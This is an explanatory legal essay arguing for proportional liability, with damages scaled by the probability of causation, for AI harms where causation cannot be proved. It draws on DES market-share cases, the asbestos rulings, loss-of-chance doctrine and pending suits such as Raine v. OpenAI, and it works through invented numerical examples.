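# Proportional liability for AI harms when causation cannot be proved

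## Why causation is hard to prove for AI, and what a proportional rule changes

Proportional liability is a rule for awarding damages when nobody can establish what caused a harm. A defendant that has broken a legal duty pays the victim's loss multiplied by the probability that the breach caused it. If the probability is 40% and the loss is €100,000, the award is €40,000. The rule belongs to tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for an injury. Lawyers and economists worked on it in the 1980s for cases of mass exposure to chemicals and radiation, where an illness might have come from a factory or arisen by chance. Injuries involving AI raise a similar difficulty because the companies that build an AI system (its developers) and those that use it (its deployers) often cannot explain a given output, and the victim usually knows even less.

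### Breach, causation and the ordinary rule

In EU countries, a victim who sues for negligence must typically prove a loss, a fault on the defendant's side and a causal link between the two, as Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe*. The fault is a breach, which means that the defendant took less care than the law requires, for example by releasing medical software without a test that a careful developer would have run.

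According to Kleinschmidt's *Causation* (2012), every European legal system starts from but-for causation. Under this test, the court considers whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's breach. If the defendant is accused of failing to act, the court has to consider whether the missing action would have prevented the harm.

Van den Bergh and Visscher, in *The Principles of European Tort Law*, illustrate the causation requirement with a cricket ground. Due care requires a ten-foot fence, but the owner builds a nine-foot one. If a ball crosses at nine and a half feet and does damage, the owner should pay, because a proper fence would have stopped it. If the ball crosses at eleven feet, the owner should not pay, although the fence was just as negligent. With an AI system, often nobody can tell whether due care would have prevented the harm. A patient may be able to show that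 the software failed and that the developer skipped a test, but have no way to show that the test would have caught the failure.

Courts usually settle doubts about causation with a threshold. The victim gets full damages if causation is more likely than not, and none otherwise. England and Scotland use this standard. German and Portuguese judges must formally be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, though Kleinschmidt notes that it is widely assumed the difference hardly ever changes the result.

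Causation can be uncertain in two ways. The source is uncertain when one of several AI systems or developers caused the harm but nobody can show which. For example, the victims of a cyberattack may know that the attacker used an AI model but not which one. The effect is uncertain when everyone knows which system the victim used but nobody can show whether the developer's breach of duty made a difference. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over a suicide, OpenAI alleged in its November 2025 answer that the user already had a mental illness. Even if a court found the chatbot's safeguards negligent, it would still have to decide whether better safeguards would have changed the outcome.

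### Evidence inside and outside the model

The best-known obstacle is the model's opacity. As Botero Arcila points out, a machine-learning system can base a classification on tens of thousands of features, and its decision rules may not make sense to any human operator. An expert witness therefore usually cannot show a court how the input led to the harmful output, the way an engineer can show how a brake failed.

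Missing records make causation just as hard to prove. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log what they asked and what the model answered. When the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy privately and no such log exists. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that requiring proof of causation rewards a developer for choosing the riskier form of release, since victims will struggle to show that the attacker used that developer's model.

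Even perfect logs would not be enough to prove but-for causation, because they record only what happened. Proof also requires showing what a safer version of the system would have done, and the developer may never have built one.

However, plaintiffs can prove a good deal without examining the model's internal workings. Ramakrishnan compares AI with human error. Courts judge negligent hiring or supervision from accident rates and the quality of training, without needing to explain how the employee's brain works. In suits over car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car's fatality rate. The same kinds of evidence exist for AI. They work well for proving breach, and they can also show that a breach raised the rate of harm across a group of users. But they rarely show which users would have escaped harm without the breach, and under the ordinary rule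 the whole award depends on that.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on proving that the breach mattered

Two American legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, disagree about how much of an obstacle this is in practice. They had already disagreed about the place of tort law in AI policy. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responded to an article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a subsidiary role. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer law review article, lists the need for provable negligence as one of two main failings of current law.

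Weil's argument for strict liability, as Ramakrishnan reports it, rests partly on the difficulty of proving causation. Suppose a model gives advice that injures someone, and the victim proves that the developer negligently skipped safety testing. The victim must still prove that more testing would have prevented the injury by leading the developer to hold the model back or add safeguards. That proof will often fail because nobody can trace the causal chain through the model. Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove negligence.

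Ramakrishnan answers that courts have faced this problem before and relaxed the proof they require. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can seldom prove that he would have heeded a warning, so American courts often presume it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happened, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Juries also usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so a judge who sees strong evidence of negligence can let a case go forward on weak evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability would not remove the difficulty, because a court would still have to decide whether the model enabled the cyberattack or contributed to the suicide.

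This is a persuasive description of what courts do, and it has support from outside the AI debate. *Insolvency and Biased Standards* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2009) cites New Jersey cases in which an increased risk was enough to put causation before a jury. It also reports that Germany's Federal Court shifts the burden of proof to a defendant who was grossly negligent. But relaxed proof helps only victims who can show clear negligence and find a receptive judge, and it doesn't change the amount a winner receives. A victim whose injury had a 40% chance of coming from the breach would get full compensation instead of none, and neither award reflects that probability.

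### The proportional rule

Proportional liability ties the award to the evidence:

damages = *p* × *L*

Here *L* is the victim's full loss and *p* is the probability of causation: the probability, given that the harm occurred, that it would not have occurred without the breach. If *r*₁ is the rate of harm with the breach and *r*₀ the rate with due care, then

*p* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

Stremitzer and Tabbach use the same formula. In one of their examples, negligence raises the risk of harm from 20% to 50%, which gives a *p* of 60%. If it raises the risk from 40% to 50%, *p* is only 20%. So *p* exceeds 50% exactly when negligence more than doubles the risk.

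The Principles of European Tort Law provide a written model of a proportional rule. A group of about twenty scholars published them in 2005 as a possible framework for European legislation. The Principles bind no court, and their approach to uncertain causes departs from the law of most EU member states. When any one of several activities may have caused the harm, Article 3:103 treats each as a cause to the extent of the likelihood that it did so, which suits cases of uncertain source. Article 3:106 reduces the claim by the likelihood that the cause lay in the victim's own sphere, such as an existing illness, which covers many cases of uncertain effect.

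The two articles do not fit perfectly when the defendant skipped a test. The other possible explanation is often that the same software would have made the same mistake even if properly tested, which attributes the harm to neither another wrongdoer nor the victim. Van den Bergh and Visscher observe that the Principles do not address whether the harm would have occurred had the defendant acted lawfully, so a court would have to extend the two articles by analogy.

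Gilead, Green and Koch, in *Causal Uncertainty and Proportional Liability*, distinguish proportional liability from the division of damages by degree of fault. Suppose a developer's untested software and a doctor's carelessness are known to have together caused an injury, and the court finds the developer 70% to blame. That percentage measures fault, and the two shares add up to the whole loss. Under proportional liability, the percentage measures the probability that the defendant caused the injury, and the victim may bear the rest of the loss.

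In an invented example, a developer releases diagnostic software without a required test. The software harms 100 of 1,000 patients, each of whom loses €100,000. The tested version would have harmed 60, all of them among the same 100. The breach therefore injured 40 more patients and added €4m of harm, but nobody can tell which 40. For each of the 100, *p* is 40%. The ordinary rule gives them nothing, while the proportional rule gives each of them €40,000, or €4m in total.

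The next table varies the number of patients whom the untested software harms and keeps the tested version at 60.

| Patients harmed | *p* | Harm added by the breach | Total under the ordinary rule | Total under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | €4m | €0 | €4m |
| 120 | 50% | €6m | €0 | €6m |
| 121 | 50.4% | €6.1m | €12.1m | €6.1m |
| 150 | 60% | €9m | €15m | €9m |

Under the ordinary rule, the developer owes nothing if 120 patients are injured and €12.1m if 121 are. If 150 are injured, it pays €15m for €9m of added harm. Under the proportional rule, the total it pays equals the added harm in every row.

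### Deterrence, and defendants who cannot pay

The economic case for the rule rests on that equality. Stremitzer and Tabbach count David Rosenberg (1984) and Steven Shavell (1985) among the scholars who proposed the rule. In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell modelled how the treatment of uncertain causes affects the incentive to reduce risk, and found that a threshold such as 50% can distort behaviour. In the example with 100 injured patients, the missing test is worth running if it costs less than €4m. Under the ordinary rule, the developer saves money by skipping the test, however cheap it is, because *p* stays below one half. Under the proportional rule, the developer owes €4m if it skips the test, so it will run any test that costs less.

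Above the threshold, the distortion is less obvious. A developer that takes due care owes nothing, so an excessive award for negligence does no harm as long as everyone knows what due care is. It does harm when courts demand too much care. Suppose the developer has run the first test and a court would wrongly demand a second, which costs €5m and would spare 35 of the remaining 60 patients a total loss of €3.5m. For those 60, *p* is 58%, so under the ordinary rule the developer would owe €6m if it skipped the second test. It therefore runs the test, even though the test costs more than the harm it prevents. Under the proportional rule, the developer would owe only €3.5m and would sensibly skip the test.

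Van den Bergh and Visscher accept the deterrence argument with reservations. The incentive is right only if all the victims sue; if only half of the 100 patients do, the developer pays €2m for €4m of harm. The ordinary rule also deters better when *p* varies between patients than when it is the same for all of them. Suppose *p* is 70% for 40 of the patients and 20% for the other 60. The breach still causes 40 injuries on average, and under the ordinary rule the developer now also pays €4m, all of it to the first group. The case for change is therefore strongest where the evidence puts a whole class of victims on the same side of the threshold of proof.

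Neither rule deters a developer that cannot pay. Suppose the test would cost €2m in delayed sales and the developer has only €1m to lose. The developer would save money by skipping the test, even though running it would prevent €4m of harm. This matters for AI because a single failure, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, could cost far more than the developer is worth.

Full liability has the same problem, since a €10m judgment takes the same €1m from this developer as a €4m judgment. More generally, a test worth running costs less than the €4m it saves, so €4m of liability is already enough reason to run it. Stremitzer and Tabbach prove in a formal model that proportional liability withstands insolvency as well as full damages do when the standard of care is right, and better when courts set it too high. Strict liability can be worse. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing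 ruin whether or not it was careful has little reason to limit a catastrophe, while under negligence it keeps some chance of escaping liability by proving reasonable care. The remedy for insolvency is compulsory insurance or minimum capital.

### Objections from fairness and cost

The most serious objection to the rule is that it makes defendants pay people they did not harm. In the example, 60 of the 100 patients would have suffered the same injury from properly tested software, yet they receive €2.4m between them. The 40 whom the breach did injure receive €2.4m less than they lost, so the errors total €4.8m. The ordinary rule's errors total only €4m, because it underpays the 40 by that amount and overpays nobody. Anyone who thinks tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the damage it did to a particular person will find the proportional rule hard to accept. But no court can identify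 the 40, and the ordinary rule's errors all favour the defendant. A careless developer keeps €4m that it would owe if the facts were known, and does so whenever the evidence is similar. That seems the worse injustice for harms that recur across thousands of users, though the objection is stronger for a one-off accident.

The proportional rule also reduces damages for victims with strong claims. A victim with a *p* of 90% receives €100,000 under the ordinary rule but €90,000 under the proportional one. Makdisi, in *Proportional Liability*, would accept this reduction and replace proof of actual causation with probable causation throughout tort law. A more cautious reform would keep full damages for victims above the usual 50% threshold and apply the proportional rule only to the others.

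That protects strong claimants but can make developers pay for more harm than their breaches add. Suppose one product harms 100 patients and another harms 150, and the tested version of each would have harmed 60. The breaches add €13m of harm. Developers would pay €13m under the fully proportional rule, €15m under the ordinary rule and €19m under the mixed rule. Damages also still jump at the threshold, though now from half to full. A legislature that worries mainly about careless developers escaping liability may think this acceptable, since a developer can avoid liability entirely by taking due care. It is harder to defend where nobody yet knows what due care requires, which is common for new AI systems.

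Another concern is that a proportional rule will encourage weak claims. A claim with a *p* of 10% is worth nothing under the ordinary rule and €10,000 under the proportional one. If it costs €15,000 to bring, few people will sue alone, but a group action that spreads the cost could make it worthwhile. In a model by Leshem and Miller (2009), cited by Stremitzer and Tabbach, full damages lead to more lawsuits than proportional damages do, but the full damages are paid whenever the defendant was negligent. The model is therefore little help in predicting the effect of a switch from the ordinary rule, which gives weak claimants no reason to sue. The mixed rule is the most exposed to this problem, because it adds damages for weak claims without reducing them for strong ones. A minimum probability of, say, 10% would keep out the weakest claims, and damages would jump by €10,000 at that threshold,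 compared with €100,000 under the ordinary rule.

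## When the harm came from one of several AI systems

Courts have awarded proportional damages most openly when the victim knew what kind of product caused the harm but not which company made it. The leading cases concern diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed from 1947 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more.

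### DES and market-share liability

Judith Sindell, whose mother took DES, had a malignant bladder tumour and needed constant monitoring for further cancer. A trial court dismissed her claim because she could not name the maker of her mother's pills. About 200 companies had produced the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California revived her claim by four votes to three.

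The judges in *Sindell* started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court made each hunter liable for the whole loss unless he could prove that the shot was not his. Sindell's appeal, however, involved only five of the 200 companies that had made the drug DES, and it was quite possible that none of the five had made the pills that harmed her. The judges therefore used each company's share of the sales of DES for preventing miscarriage to measure the likelihood that it had made those pills.

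Under the court's rule, the plaintiff must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company then owes a part of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born. The court set no minimum for a substantial share, though it mentioned a proposal of 75 to 80%.

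The proportional formula uses a company's market share as the probability. Suppose DES injures 1,000 women, who each lose €100,000, and one company has 30% of the market. Its pills injured about 300 of the women, causing €30m of harm. If it pays 30% of every woman's loss, it also pays €30m. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay a woman it had probably never harmed. That is true of any company with less than half the market, but over many cases its total payments still roughly match the harm its pills caused.

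California later confirmed that liability was several, so each company owes only its own share. If the makers of 20% of the DES have closed, the victim cannot recover that 20% of the damages. Litigation over which market to measure lasted years before the state chose national sales.

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals drew on that experience. With nearly 500 DES cases pending in the state, it used national market shares from the start. Unlike California's court, it held companies liable even if they could prove they had not supplied a particular victim. A company should not escape liability, the court reasoned, because it "manufactured a more identifiable pill, or sold only to certain drugstores", as quoted in the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet. Only companies that had never sold DES for use in pregnancy could avoid paying.

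New York based liability on the risk that each company had created nationwide. But a company with a distinctive pill may pay twice. It can owe full damages to women who remember the pill, and damages in proportion to its national market share to women who certainly took another brand. California's rule releases the company from claims by women who took another brand.

### Asbestos and shares of risk in England

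English courts reached a similar result in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos dust while working for several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer was liable if its breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease.

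In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to a share that matched its contribution to the risk, which depended on the length and intensity of the exposure and the type of asbestos. Mr Barker had also breathed in asbestos while self-employed, and the employers did not have to pay for that part of the risk.

Many employers from those decades had closed and left no traceable insurer, so victims stood to lose much of their compensation. Within three months, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made each negligent employer liable to a mesothelioma victim for the whole loss. An employer that pays can recover contributions from the others. But the Act covers only mesothelioma, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal followed *Barker* in a lung cancer case. An English court that extended *Fairchild* to AI would therefore probably award proportional damages.

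It is uncertain whether a court would extend *Fairchild* to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) is a Legal Statement that covers AI and causation, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that explains how English law applies to new technology. It does not bind the courts. According to its passage on *Fairchild*, quoted in Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the opacity of AI may make it impossible to show what would have happened without the breach, and this "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way".

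Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports a firmer position, that nothing prevents courts from applying *Fairchild* to AI. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's phrase "no reason in principle" refers to a separate doctrine, material contribution to damage. That doctrine applies when several wrongdoers add to a single harm and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, for example when several automated systems together overload a hospital's network. The taskforce's quoted words on *Fairchild* itself only raise the possibility of applying it to AI.

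Another obstacle is Lord Hoffmann's statement in *Barker* that the *Fairchild* exception requires the competing causes to operate in the same way, as dust from two factories does. Two chatbots that gave the same dangerous advice might meet that condition, but a chatbot and an existing illness probably would not.

### Lior's proposal for AI

The American legal scholar Anat Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts should use market-share liability when a victim cannot tell which company's AI system caused the harm. A few very large companies dominate the industry, so a victim could sue most of the market at once. Their models also rely on similar methods. Lior suggests that some injuries, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, may take years to appear, as injuries from the drug DES did. She adds that the rule would encourage companies to track the products they release.

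Lior also argues that companies that learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards share some moral responsibility when a flawed product reaches the public. This argument fits poorly with the case she relies on. The Supreme Court of California refused to base liability on shared industry standards, partly because companies in every industry copy their rivals' methods. It based liability on market share instead, because each company would then pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused.

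Market-share liability depends on the products being interchangeable. A company's share of DES sales matched its share of the harm because every company's pills were equally dangerous. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the doctrine to other products. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it for lead paint because the pigments differed in chemical make-up, lead content and toxicity.

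AI models also differ in how safe they are. One model may refuse to help write malicious software while another complies. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites audits that found open-source models less safe than closed ones. So even when models are trained in similar ways, usage may not be a fair measure of the risk each one poses. Market-share liability would work better where several companies host identical copies of one model with the same safeguards, and the victim does not know which company's copy produced the harmful answer.

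### Weighting usage by risk

For models that differ, a court could multiply each developer's share of usage by the rate at which its model produces harmful outputs. If *u* is a developer's share of usage and *r* is its harmful-output rate, then

share of liability = (*u* × *r*) / (sum of *u* × *r* for all developers)

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's highest court set a precedent for this by making each DES company liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the plaintiff. The New York Court of Appeals considered this the most refined approach, but did not want juries to reassess dozens of companies in each of hundreds of cases. This may be easier with AI, because the same tests of a model could be used in every claim about the same kind of harm.

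In the following invented example, three models handle 100 million uses a year between them, and each harmful output costs someone €1,000.

| Developer | Share of usage | Harmful outputs per 10,000 uses | Harm caused | Payment if liability follows usage | Risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | €5m | €10.5m | 24% |
| B | 30% | 2 | €6m | €6.3m | 29% |
| C | 20% | 5 | €10m | €4.2m | 48% |

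The risk-weighted shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. If liability followed usage alone, A would pay more than twice the harm caused by its model, which is the safest of the three, while C would pay less than half the harm caused by its own. C would also have little reason to spend €2m on halving its harmful-output rate, because this would prevent €5m of harm but reduce its payments by only €1m. Under risk-weighted shares, its payments would fall by the full €5m.

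Both figures have to relate to the kind of harm in the case. A model that handles medical questions safely may still help with a cyberattack. Attackers also tend to look for models with weak safeguards, so a model with 20% of ordinary usage could account for most of the malicious use.

### The share of a careful developer

The DES plaintiffs accused all the companies of the same failures to test the drug and warn of its dangers. AI developers may differ in how careful they were, and under negligence law a developer that took due care owes nothing. If A took due care, a victim who lost €100,000 would receive about €28,600 from B and €47,600 from C, and the remaining €23,800 would go unpaid.

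A court could instead make the careless developers cover the shortfall. Washington's highest court did something similar in *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). When companies could not prove their actual market share, it raised their shares until the plaintiff recovered in full. If a court did this to B and C, B would pay €37,500 and C would pay €62,500, and part of that would be for harm from A's model.

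*Barker* supports the opposite result, since it left the victim to bear the part of the risk for which no defendant was at fault. This fits negligence law better, because someone who knows that A's model injured her has no claim if A was careful. It would be odd for her to gain a claim because she does not know which model injured her.

On the same logic, B and C should owe even less than their risk-weighted shares. Suppose even a careful developer cannot get below A's rate of 1 harmful output per 10,000 uses. Half of B's harmful outputs and a fifth of C's would then have occurred even with due care. The probability that B's breach caused a given injury is 28.6% × 50%, or about 14%. For C it is 47.6% × 80%, or about 38%. The victim would receive about €52,400 in total. Across all victims, B and C would pay €11m of the €21m, and the other €10m is harm that careful developers would also have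 caused. Under strict liability, which does not require a breach, A, B and C would each pay their full risk-weighted share and the victim would recover the full loss.

### Open releases and missing logs

As Ramakrishnan argues, requiring proof of causation rewards a developer for publishing a model's weights, because no usage logs then exist. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive because a court may find the open release itself careless, but strict liability does nothing to offset it.

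Liability by shares could remove the advantage developers gain when use of their models can't be traced, depending on whether a developer may use its logs to clear itself. Suppose three careless developers, D, E and F, face claims over 100 cyberattacks that each caused €100,000 of harm. D logs all use of its model, while E and F have published their weights. Attackers used D's model in 40 of the attacks, E's in 40 and F's in 20. If every victim must identify the model used, D pays €4m and the others pay nothing, because only the attacks made with D's model can be traced.

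For AI, California's rule is clearly better than New York's because it removes the reward for having no logs. Under California's rule, D still pays €4m for the attacks in its logs, which also show that it did not cause the other 60. E and F divide those 60 in proportion to their usage, so E pays €4m and F pays €2m. D would also have paid €4m if it had kept no logs, because it would then owe 40% of the total. Under New York's rule, D would pay €4m for the attacks in its logs plus 40% of the other €6m, or €6.4m altogether, so it would still be better off without logs.

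All this assumes that somebody can estimate how much people use E's and F's models. Downloads are a poor measure, since one copy may serve a million people or sit unused, and users pass on modified versions. Hosting companies could report how often customers run each open model, but their reports would miss private use. For cyberattacks, criminal investigations might provide better evidence. If the police examined attackers' computers in 50 cases and found E's model in 20, that would suggest a share of 40% without any count of total usage. The estimate would be skewed if the attackers the police catch prefer different models from those who escape.

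If courts underestimate how much open models are used, developers will again benefit from avoiding logs. Courts could make the developer bear the uncertainty, as Washington's rule did. It presumed equal market shares, and a company that wanted to pay less had to prove that its share was smaller. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to track the use of their open models, but it could ruin a university laboratory whose model hardly anyone used.

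Mandagere explains a related principle in English law: a court will judge the victim's evidence generously if the defendant's breach of duty created the gap in it. The taskforce suggests that this could apply when a developer should have ensured that a system recorded certain inputs but did not. The principle would help victims less when the weights are published, since the developer has no way to log what people do on their own machines. A victim would probably have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights at all.

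### Dividing liability by intent

Hilbert, a communication scholar, proposes dividing liability according to what each party intended. Hilbert traces an AI system from the choice of its objective through training, deployment and use to the monitoring of its effects. A party's share depends on how much its intentions shaped the harmful output, and a more specific intention brings more responsibility. A company that deploys a companion chatbot for teenagers without safeguards might therefore owe more than the developer of the underlying model. Hilbert would have courts set these shares by a rule, as they do when they apportion fault, and does not treat them as precise probabilities.

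This approach is useful when several parties contributed to one known system, but it cannot show which of several systems caused the harm. If two developers had the same intentions, their models are equally dangerous, and one model is used five times as much, that model is five times as likely to be the source. But usage figures cannot divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer of the same system.

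A court could use the two methods together. In the earlier example, there is a 47.6% chance that C's model caused the injury. If the model's developer and deployer were both at fault, and due care would have prevented any injury the model caused, they would together owe €47,600 of a €100,000 loss. If the court held the developer 70% responsible and the deployer 30%, the developer would pay about €33,300 and the deployer about €14,300.

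The intent-based percentages would be much harder to check than the probabilities. Better data can correct an estimate of usage, but no comparable evidence shows whether a developer's intentions justify assigning it 70% or 40% of the responsibility. Hilbert accepts that courts need clearer precedents and suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste clean-up.

Intent could also restore the advantage of open release. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility from the developer of an open model to the people who deploy and use it. After a cyberattack with a private copy, the victim often cannot find those people.

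## When it is unclear whether the AI made the difference

When it is clear which AI system was involved but not whether due care would have prevented the harm, the closest precedents are medical cases. A patient whose doctor diagnosed a cancer late can rarely show that an earlier diagnosis would have saved him. Some courts therefore compensate the patient or his family for the reduction in his chance of recovery, a doctrine known as loss of chance.

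### The lost chance in *Herskovits*

In 1974 Leslie Herskovits went to a hospital in Washington state with chest pain and a persistent cough, and its doctors gave him cough medicine. In mid-1975 he learned that he had lung cancer, about six months later than he could have. He died in 1977. According to his widow's expert, an earlier diagnosis might have given him a 39% chance of surviving five years, compared with 25% after the delay. He would probably have died either way, so the trial court dismissed her claim.

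The Supreme Court of Washington in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983) revived the widow's suit by six votes to three, but the six disagreed about why. Two would have let a jury decide, on weaker evidence than usual, that the delay caused the death. The other four, in an opinion by Justice Pearson, treated the reduced chance of survival itself as the injury. The widow could prove that injury in the normal way, because the delay had probably reduced her husband's chance of survival. Her damages would be a percentage of the full value of his life.

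It is easy to pick the wrong percentage. Imagine 100 patients in Herskovits's position. With an early diagnosis 39 survive, and with a late one 25 do, so the delay costs 14 lives. Each patient loses 14 percentage points of chance when the doctor makes the mistake. But 75 of the 100 die, and 61 of those would have died anyway. For a patient who has died, the probability of causation is therefore

*p* = (75 − 61) / 75 = 14/75, or about 19%

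If each death is a loss of €100,000, the delay causes €1.4m of harm. Paying 14% of that loss to each of the 100 patients costs €1.4m, and so does paying 14/75 of it to each of the 75 who die. The first method gives some of the money to the 25 who survive.

If a court awards 14% only to the families of those who died, the total will be €1.05m, a quarter less than the harm. This is a real risk because patients who recover have little reason to sue.

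Justice Brachtenbach, who dissented, objected to relying on statistics alone. Suppose one company runs three blue cabs in a town, another runs a single yellow one, and a cab of unknown colour hits a pedestrian. If the 75% probability were enough, the blue company would have to pay for every such accident. This is a good objection to awarding full damages on statistics alone, but under a proportional rule the blue company would pay 75% of each loss and the yellow company 25%, which is about what their cabs would have caused. Brachtenbach also wanted evidence that tied the statistics to the particular patient, such as the position of the tumour. A proportional rule could use such evidence to make *p* more accurate.

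### Massachusetts and England

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008) also treated the lost chance as the injury. For about three years, a doctor had failed to order tests for a patient at high risk of stomach cancer. The jury put full damages at $875,000 and the patient's original chance of survival at 37.5%, and awarded his family $328,125 for the lost chance.

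The court upheld the award and set out a formula for later cases. Jurors subtract the chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it and multiply full damages by the difference. In the court's example, the chance falls from 45% to 15% and full damages are $600,000, so the award is $180,000. But if the patient has died, *p* is 30/85, or about 35%, and the award should be about $212,000. The two methods agree only when the mistake leaves the patient with no chance of survival.

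The judges gave several reasons for compensating a lost chance. Under the ordinary rule, a doctor whose patient already has a less than even chance of survival cannot be liable for the death, however careless the treatment. The doctor's negligence also makes it impossible to know what proper treatment would have achieved. And cancer specialists use survival statistics every day, so an estimate of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51%.

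Three years earlier, in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords had rejected a similar claim by three votes to two. Dr Scott told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the nine-month delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance but not one who loses a 45% chance. English courts already compensate a client whose solicitor misses the deadline for a lawsuit with uncertain prospects, and he saw no reason to treat health as less important than money.

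Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, replied that a disease takes its course for definite reasons, even if nobody knows them. The delay either shortened Gregg's life or did not, and if nobody knows which, the burden of proof decides the case. He thought that every proposed limit on the doctrine was arbitrary, and that Parliament should decide whether to make a change without limits, given its cost to insurers and the National Health Service. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a comment written on the day of the judgment, the legal scholar Robert Stevens noted that Baroness Hale distinguished money from health, since a lost chance of profit is itself a financial loss but a lost chance of avoiding an injury is not itself an injury.

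Lord Hoffmann's point about definite causes is true but does not justify the ordinary rule. The asbestos fibre in *Fairchild* also had a definite source, and the Lords still let the victims recover damages. His case for leaving the change to Parliament is stronger, because a court cannot easily predict what a new liability will cost.

Under the Massachusetts jury instruction *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider proportional damages for the lost chance only if they find that the doctor was negligent but did not cause the death. A family that proves causation on the balance of probabilities still receives full damages, as under the mixed rule.

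### Software that misses a diagnosis

The same arithmetic works for an AI system that reads medical scans. In an invented example, a developer skips a test that would have led it to correct a fault, and the software then misses a patient's lung tumour. The delayed diagnosis cuts her chance of survival from 39% to 25%, as in *Herskovits*. The corrected version would have had a 90% chance of finding the tumour, and the hospital's doctors follow up 80% of the tumours the software reports. She would therefore have had a 72% chance of an early diagnosis, so she lost 72% of the 14 points, or about 10 points. Her chance of dying after the delayed diagnosis was 75%, so if she dies, *p* is 10/75, or about 13%.

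A court that follows *Matsuyama* might reach a different figure. The patient has to prove on the balance of probabilities that the breach reduced her chance. Because 72% is more than half, the court might treat the early diagnosis as proved and award her 14% of the loss. If that probability were 42%, it might award nothing. The ordinary threshold can therefore still apply at an earlier step in a loss of chance claim. Pearson noticed a similar gap in the evidence in *Herskovits*, where nobody knew how advanced the tumour had been in December 1974, so he called 14 percentage points the maximum reduction.

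### Extending the doctrine beyond medicine

In *Mohr v. Grantham* (2011), Washington's highest court applied loss of chance to a stroke patient who had survived with a permanent disability. The claim was still against doctors and a hospital. Massachusetts expressly limited its doctrine to medical malpractice because good statistics are more likely to exist in medicine, doctors undertake to give patients the best chance they can, many patients start with a less than even chance, and patients are less able than doctors to prevent the harm.

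These reasons fit diagnostic software in a hospital quite well, but they fit a general-purpose chatbot less well, because its developer may never have undertaken to look after anyone's health. A court may soon have to consider this. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. If he proves negligence, the difficulty in *Herskovits* will remain, along with the question of whether better advice would have sent him to a doctor sooner.

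In England the doctrine applies more widely outside medicine. English courts have compensated a woman who missed the final stage of a beauty contest because nobody told her about her interview, and the House of Lords has accepted that workers can sue if a careless reference deprives them of the chance of a job. Recruitment software that wrongly rejects an applicant causes much the same loss. If she would have been one of five equally strong finalists, a court could award her 20% of what the job was worth.

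Claims for physical injury are harder because English law treats the victim's own decisions differently from a third party's. A victim can sometimes recover for the lost chance that a third party would have acted differently, though mostly for financial loss. But he must prove on the balance of probabilities what he would have done himself, which is often the hardest thing to prove for someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice.

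### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a dispute over whether an AI made the difference. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. It alleges that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT, that he obtained information elsewhere, including from another AI platform, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

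The suit is ongoing. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that families in several such cases were arguing them in a San Francisco court.

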